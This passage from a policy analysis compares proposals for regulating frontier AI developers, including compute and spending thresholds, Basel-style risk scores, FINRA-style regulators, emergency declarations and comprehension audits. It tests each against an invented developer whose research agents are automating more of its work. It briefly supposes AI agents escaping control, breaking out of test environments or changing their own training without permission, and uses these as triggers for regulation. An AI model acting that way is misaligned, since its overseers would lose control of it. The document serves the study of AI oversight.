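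Automated research makes the definition even harder. Suppose a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should count because a covered model helped create it, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. They also ask about the next model, which the new one might help design. The FRONTIER Act addresses a small part of this problem. An emergency order would extend to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, but apparently not to models that only use a design the restricted model discovered.

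Regulating companies only when their models show dangerous properties would avoid relying on compute, but it would give companies a reason not to look for those properties. A trigger based on research automation would create the same incentive, because the company that measured its automation most carefully would be the first to meet the trigger. Under a spending threshold, careful measurement does not increase a company's burden.

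Ball and Ramakrishnan take finance and insurance as precedents for regulating AI developers. A drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. They supervise a bank as a company because a problem inside it can make its products dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank, because much of the risk comes from how it guards its secrets, checks its staff and uses its models internally.

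A developer could try to split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as banking law does, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. They accept that entity-based rules would not be enough if powerful AI becomes cheap, since a small company could then do great harm while spending far less than $1 billion.

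Like the EU's compute presumption, a spending threshold doesn't measure how far a company has automated its research. This is acceptable if the threshold only determines who must report, which is largely how Ball and Ramakrishnan see it. They want regulation to help the public learn about the risks before anyone has to define them. Regulators would still need a second trigger, based on the reports, to determine when heavier duties begin.

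### Basel rules for AI companies

The comparison with bank capital goes back at least to Vipra and Korinek (2023), who noted in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks. They suggested that regulators could require frontier developers to invest proportionally in safety research, but did not propose a ratio.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a full system, based on this comparison, for governing the models that companies use internally. "Macroprudential" rules protect the financial system as a whole, whereas other rules keep each bank sound. The paper matches six parts of the Basel framework with AI counterparts and adds a reporting channel for a government coordinator to pass warnings to groups of experts.

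The main formula estimates how much damage a model could do if its goals were wrong:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy, and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1 and are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model with *C* = 4 × 10²⁶, *A* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.2 would score 4 × 10²⁵.

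Mehta considers it an advantage that *A* and *R* move with the frontier, but this gives the formula the same problem as the Basel score. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the first model's *A* falls to 0.25 and its score halves, although the model is no less dangerous. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, no score would change for that reason. The formula could therefore miss much of what makes automated research worrying.

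Reach is also difficult to define for a model that does research. If *R* counts current users, a model used only by its developer's staff scores close to zero. The same model could score close to 1 if *R* counts every future model it helps to build. Mehta would set a small minimum for *R* so that an isolated frontier model does not appear harmless, but the formula needs a rule for models that do research.

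Two other measures reflect how well a model has been tested. One adds up the hours experts have spent trying to break the model, with less weight for testers who are less independent or have less access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours by independent testers who can only send the model questions count the same as 100 hours by those who can examine its internals. The other measure scores, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. High-risk or poorly tested models would be subject to stricter isolation, limits on tools, slower deployment and more audits.

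Mehta would place the largest companies in a tier of Systemically Important AI Institutions, explicitly modeled on the G-SIB designation. The tier would cover companies whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the whole AI sector, because of their capabilities, their share of computing power or the number of other firms that depend on them. Mehta does not give a score or a cutoff, so the tier relies on broad criteria, like FSOC's test, rather than a formula like the one that makes the Basel list predictable.

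Mehta's Capability Surge Index is the counterpart to the credit-to-GDP gap. It measures how fast the combined Effective Compute-at-Risk of these companies' leading models has been growing, along with results from tests of dangerous capabilities and autonomous work. A coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could depart from it, an approach Mehta calls "guided discretion". Unlike the credit gap, the index has no published schedule that converts it into a level of control.

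A more serious difficulty is that the index measures only how fast the companies' combined score is growing. Suppose the score rises from 3 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ in one quarter and then stays there. The index would show growth of 50% and then zero, so following it would mean tightening the controls and then relaxing them while the models were at their most powerful. Mehta argues that rules that visibly relax in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government. That may be true, but for research automation the level of the score probably matters at least as much as its growth.

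Companies would also try to lower their scores without reducing the danger, as banks did when they chose favorable assumptions for their own risk models. The Basel rules now set a floor on the results banks can use from these models. If a bank's model puts its risk-weighted assets at €60 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank must use at least €72.5 billion. Mehta proposes a similar floor based on standard tables for autonomy and reach, together with outside audits.

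Thomas prefers to model AI regulation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. An AI version would cover companies with models trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, and officials could also designate individual companies that had plainly arranged their business to avoid the rules. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. Thomas considers committees of several agencies, such as FSOC, too cumbersome to supervise the new body. Thomas reported that in July 2026 the White House was reviewing a proposal for a FINRA-style regulator that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

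The proposals differ widely in how a company could contest a decision and how the duties would end.

| Proposal | How a company could contest a decision | How duties end | Stated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Hearing before a fine; no special appeal against designation | No procedure for removing a designation | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Hearing, then federal court | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary acts | None for its orders |
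| ARI | A court must approve any extension of an emergency order | The whole law expires after nine years unless Congress renews it | SEC filings, bank supervision, oversight of auditors |
| IFP | Nothing binding to contest | Not specified | None for its thresholds |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Not specified | Spending falls below the threshold | Financial and insurance regulation |
| Mehta | Court review of designation | Controls relax as growth slows; the legislature must renew the regime periodically | Basel rules and FSOC |
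| Thomas | The private body's board, then its supervisor, then a court | Not specified | FINRA |
| Gomez and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | WHO reporting rules, financial incident rules |

### Where the financial analogy breaks down

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison has limits. An auditor can check a bank's capital because assets, debts and capital have to balance, but nothing comparable constrains a claim about an AI model's capability. Banks' trading partners also constantly reassess their risks and charge more when they become worried, which gives regulators a warning that does not depend on the banks' own reports. No market assesses the safety of an AI company's internal models in this way.

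Credit booms build up over years, while Mehta expects AI capabilities to surge over weeks or quarters. A regulator that had to give 12 months' notice before raising a requirement, as authorities do for the countercyclical buffer, would usually be too late. If bank buffers fail, a central bank can still lend to the banks. Nobody has an equivalent tool for an AI system that has escaped control, so the preventive rules would have to work better than they do in finance.

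Capital also absorbs a bank's losses whatever their cause, so €5 billion of capital covers a €5 billion loss. Safety testing may make an accident less likely, but it does not cover the losses if one happens. Mehta's "buffers" are restrictions on how a company works, and Vipra and Korinek's safety spending is an investment that may not succeed. Both ideas may still be good ones, but raising either requirement offers much less certain protection than raising a bank's capital requirement.

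In a crisis, an AI buffer would have to work differently from the countercyclical buffer that banks hold. Authorities release the bank buffer to keep banks lending, but regulators would want to tighten controls on automated research if it became dangerous. Mehta's design relaxes the controls when progress slows, so they rise and fall like the bank buffer, but relaxing them serves a different purpose.

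The analogy works best for weaknesses that several companies share. Mehta lists common designs, training data, cloud providers and software tools, through which one problem could affect many companies at once. A technique that defeats one company's safeguards might work on its rivals' models the same week. A central body could see such a pattern when no single company can. Automated research fits the analogy less well, because one company could accelerate its research dangerously without any of the others failing or knowing about it.

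Mehta also anticipates the objection that ratios, tiers and buffers would look rigorous but lack the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta answers that the system copies what the Basel rules do, not their exact form, and that trials would show whether the measures are any good. This is a fair defense of a voluntary trial, which Mehta proposes first. It would not justify binding limits on a company because of its score, since nobody has yet shown that a high Effective Compute-at-Risk predicts harm.

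The last problem is who would run such a system. Bank supervisors existed long before the Basel Committee gave them a formula, but neither of Mehta's suggested hosts, CAISI and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, has the power to require reports of AI incidents. A government with this power could also misuse it to spy on companies or punish those it disliked. Mehta would limit what the government could collect and require the legislature to renew its powers. Thomas would rely on a board with a majority of independent members whom the President could not remove. That board would be better protected from political pressure but easier for the companies to influence, because they would elect some of its members and help choose the rest.

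## One case of research automation run through each design

This case uses an invented AI developer whose agents finished 23% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October. The percentages and the method of calculating them are OpenAI's. Everything else about the case, including every threshold, is illustrative. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a level at which its published automation metrics would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

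Suppose a law takes effect on November 1, 2026, the day the regulator receives the October figure. A reading of 45% is enough to open a case, and the full duty is to reserve 20% of the developer's research computing for safety work. The rate rose by 23 points in seven months, or 3.29 points a month. If that continues, the reading *t* months after October will be

46 + 3.29*t*

which gives 56% in January 2027 and 85% in October 2027.

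### A council vote on the developer

Besides the reading, a council like FSOC would need to explain how the agents' work could cause serious harm outside the company, and roughly how much. The developer's best challenge is to argue, as MetLife did successfully, that the council has described the company without showing what harm would follow. The developer could also dispute the trend, because staff may have changed what they delegate, and EconoTimes reported that OpenAI used an updated method for its comparison.

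If designation took about nine months, as in AIG's uncontested case, the council would designate the developer in August 2027. If it took 17 months, as in MetLife's case, the designation would come in April 2028. A linear rise would have passed 100% by then, which is impossible, so the rise would have to slow at some point. An S-shaped curve through the same two readings, on which the odds of success grow by a constant factor each month, gives 92% for that month.

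Evaluating firms causes more of this delay than holding hearings. FSOC had already spent nine months evaluating individual firms when it neared its first vote, American Banker's *FSOC nears vote on naming systemically risky nonbanks* reported. It proposed designating Prudential in June 2013, held an oral hearing in July and took its final vote in September, according to Financial Advisor. A council would therefore save more time by already having the evidence than by skipping the hearing. FSOC was poorly placed to learn this from its own cases because it had not centrally recorded key dates or tracked how long each stage took, according to *Further Actions Could Improve the Nonbank Designation Process* (2014), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

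A 180-day off-ramp like the one in FSOC's 2026 proposal would add to the delay, and the developer's reading would rise by about 19 points in the meantime.

The developer could have its designation removed by a court or a later council vote. GE Capital earned its release by breaking itself up, and the developer's equivalent would be to give much of its research back to people while rivals kept their agents. AIG shrank much less before its release. According to Gelzinis (2017), it had $549 billion in assets when FSOC designated it and still had $500 billion around the time it was released. Gelzinis argued that AIG's distress could still threaten financial stability. A developer might therefore reasonably wait for new council members instead of cutting back its automation.

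### A score relative to rivals

Suppose the score is the developer's share of all the research tasks that AI completes unaided at the leading companies, multiplied by 10,000, with a cutoff of 3,000. In March the developer's agents completed 230 of 1,000 tasks and its rivals' agents completed 690 in total, so the developer's score was 2,500. In October the developer's agents completed 460.

If the rivals' total stayed at 690, the score is now 4,000 and the law covers the developer. If the rivals' total also doubled, the score is still 2,500 and the developer has no duty, even though AI is doing twice as much research across the industry.

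Timing makes this worse because, with the Basel list's delay, an AI list published in November 2026 would describe December 2025, before the rise began. The developer could appear on the list no earlier than November 2027, and it could avoid that list too by postponing work. On the linear path, its agents would complete about 526 tasks in December 2026. If they completed only 295 and left the rest for January, the score would stay just below the cutoff. Averaging over the year would make such postponement much less effective.

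The regulator would need comparable counts from every company, and the developer's best challenge would be that the regulator doesn't have them. A rival that records ten small jobs as one project lowers its own count and raises the developer's score. Rivals' counts would also affect when the designation ends. If the developer stayed at 460 tasks, it would drop below the cutoff once the others reached a combined 1,074.

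### A sliding buffer

Let the duty rise in a straight line from zero at a reading of 25% to its maximum at 75%. October's reading gives

(46 − 25) / (75 − 25) = 42%

of the maximum, so the developer must reserve 8.4% of its research computing instead of 20%. At 3.29 points a month, the reading needs another 29 / 3.29 = 8.8 months to reach 75%. It gets there in July 2027. If the regulator gives 12 months' notice, as bank authorities may, the 42% duty begins in November 2027, after the guide has already reached 100%.

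The result depends on several assumptions, which the table varies one at a time.

| Assumption | Duty for October's reading | Months until the maximum | Duty the guide suggests 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rise | 42% | 8.8 | 100% |
| S-shaped curve | 42% | 8.4 | 100% |
| Doubling every seven months | 42% | 4.9 | 100% |
| Linear rise at half the speed | 42% | 17.7 | 81% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks (13% to 35%) | 20% | 12.7 | 95% |
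| Duty rises between 40% and 90% | 12% | 13.4 | 91% |

In half of these cases, the notice period ends before the reading reaches the maximum, but the duty is still far too low. On the linear path, the reading rises by 39 points during 12 months of notice, which is 79% of the range between no duty and the full duty. With three months of notice, it would rise by about 20% of that range.

The regulator could instead announce the duty it expects to need when the notice ends. Overestimating would do fairly little harm, because the regulator could cancel the increase before it took effect, as the Bank of England did in 2016 and 2020. But the decision would then depend on a forecast, which the developer would challenge. The developer could cite the table, where using longer tasks halves today's duty. The reading may also become less reliable over the year. METR's evaluators describe capabilities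 relevant to AI research as improving rapidly but getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Leaving is simple in principle, because the duty falls with the reading. If the reading never falls, the buffer becomes a permanent requirement.

### An emergency declaration that expires

The WHO's Director-General took two days to declare an emergency over Bundibugyo virus, and an official who moved as quickly here would act on November 3, 2026. If the declaration took 350 days, as it did in the previous Congolese Ebola emergency, it would come on October 17, 2027. The law would have to specify what a declaration activates, which here is the 20% reserve for three months.

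The official would need evidence of an extraordinary event, and the developer's best reply is that there hasn't been one. On the linear path, its reading was 43% in September and 46% in October and will be 49% in November, so no month stands out. The official would have a much stronger case if the reading had jumped 15 points in a month, or if agents had broken out of a test environment.

A declaration made on November 3 would expire on February 3, 2027. By then the reading would be 56%, so the duty could end with automation higher than when it began. If the official could renew the declaration whenever the reading was above 45%, it might go on indefinitely, as the polio emergency has.

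### A presumption the developer can rebut

Under a presumption like the EU's, the duty would apply on November 1 and the developer would have two weeks to notify the regulator. The regulator would need no evidence beyond the 46% reading. The developer would then have to show that this figure overstates the danger, and would probably start by pointing to the mix of tasks behind it.

Suppose the developer delegates only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code to run finished models, and matches OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% on them. A mix of 39% monitoring and 61% coding gives a reading of 46%. With 37% monitoring and 63% coding, the reading is just under 45%. The developer could therefore have avoided the presumption by switching about one task in fifty from monitoring to coding. Pointing this out would help its rebuttal, but it would also show other companies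 how to stay below the threshold.

Some researchers doubt that any such number can work. In a survey of 25 AI researchers cited by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, one argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the feared intelligence explosion. That seems true of the 45% figure, which doesn't measure how fast AI is improving. The objection is stronger against heavy duties than against a demand for information.

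The developer would have to comply with the duty while it argued its rebuttal, and the EU has no published ruling that shows how long that might take. If the rebuttal failed, a law could still end the duty after six months of readings below the threshold.

### Speed and the cost of a mistake

A false alarm diverts some of the developer's computing until the mistake is corrected. The table gives the amount diverted in months or days of the developer's total research computing. The assumed durations are 15 months for a wrong designation, as in MetLife's case, one year for a wrong score, one quarter for the buffer once it takes effect, and three months for the declaration. The six months assumed for a ruling on the rebuttal is a guess.

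| Design | First binding duty | Reading by then, if linear | Computing diverted by a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | August 2027 to April 2028 | 76% to 100% | 3 months |
| Relative score | November 2027, or never | 85% | 2.4 months |
| Sliding buffer | November 2027 | 85% | 8 days |
| Emergency declaration | November 2026 to October 2027 | 46% to 82% | 18 days |
| Presumption | November 2026 | 46% | 1.2 months |

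The diverted computing is still useful because it goes to safety research. A ban on using agents would probably hurt more than the 20% reserve. EconoTimes reported that in an OpenAI survey posing a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing to keep the agents.

A shorter commitment justifies acting on weaker evidence. Suppose missing a real danger would do as much harm as losing 27 months of research computing. This figure is invented, and the true harm could be far greater. Under the expected-cost rule, the council should designate the developer if the probability of danger is above 3 / (3 + 27), or 10%. For a three-month declaration, the threshold is 0.6 / (0.6 + 27), or about 2%, provided the official renews the declaration if the danger persists.

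The buffer limits the harm from a mistaken designation, because a regulator that discovers its error during the notice year can cancel the duty before the developer diverts anything. But if the danger is real, the developer spends that year without any restriction. Only the presumption and a prompt declaration would bind the developer before its agents were finishing about three quarters of these tasks unaided, and the presumption would do so without relying on an official's willingness to act.

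### Automatic reports with discretionary restrictions

A law could make reporting automatic at 25% and leave restrictions to a council. If such a law had been in force since the spring, April's reading of 26% would have started monthly reports, and the council would have had seven of them by November 1. If the reports replaced the evidence-gathering that took up most of MetLife's case, the council could propose a restriction on November 1 and take its final vote 15 weeks later, as FSOC did with MetLife. The restriction would begin in mid-February 2027, when the reading would be 56%.

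The reports would need to contain more than the completion rate. They could include the results of comprehension audits, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they had fixed the problem, and repeated failures would suspend their unit's authority to release anything. Staff could appeal. With these results, a council could restrict only the research that staff couldn't explain. To challenge a restriction, the developer would have to dispute specific findings about its own staff, which is harder than disputing an average. Passing the audit would also give the council a natural point at which to lift the restriction.

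The strongest objection is that the council might read the reports and do nothing. Each report would show a rise of about three points, so no month would stand out as the time to act. During the years when FSOC's designations committee did not meet, its other committees kept monitoring, and member agencies told CIGFO that FSOC could fulfill its responsibilities that way. They may well be right, but those years show how easily monitoring can continue without leading to a decision.

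A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring the council to publish a reasoned decision when the reading reaches 50% and again when it reaches 75%. On the linear path, the reading would reach those levels on January 1 and August 1, 2027. The council could still decline to act, but it would have to publicly justify that choice.

### A provisional order followed by review

FSOC's emergency waiver works this way, and the rule reproduced by LegalFix requires FSOC to give the firm written reasons after the review. If the regulator ordered the 20% reserve on November 1 under the same 55-day limit, the review would end by late December. If the order was mistaken, the developer would lose at most the equivalent of 11 days of research computing.

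Acting before the review also has little benefit in this case, because the reading would rise only from 46% to about 52% during a 55-day review. If 46% doesn't justify the duty, waiting until 52% probably wouldn't be a disaster. A provisional order makes much more sense when the danger could arrive within days, for example if agents had started changing their own training without permission.

The strongest objection is that the review may not determine whether the automation is dangerous. The regulator would issue the order because it couldn't tell, and 55 days later it might still not know. Officials would then be tempted to keep the order, since they would take the blame if they lifted it and something went wrong. The order is meant to be temporary, but it could last for years without new evidence.

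A rule that the order lapses unless the government proves its case would prevent this. But the developer holds most of the evidence, so it could win by revealing as little as possible. The law would therefore have to give the regulator access to the developer's systems and records as soon as the order took effect, and let the reviewer count any refusal against the developer. Even then, the government might lose a case because nobody could yet demonstrate a danger that was real.
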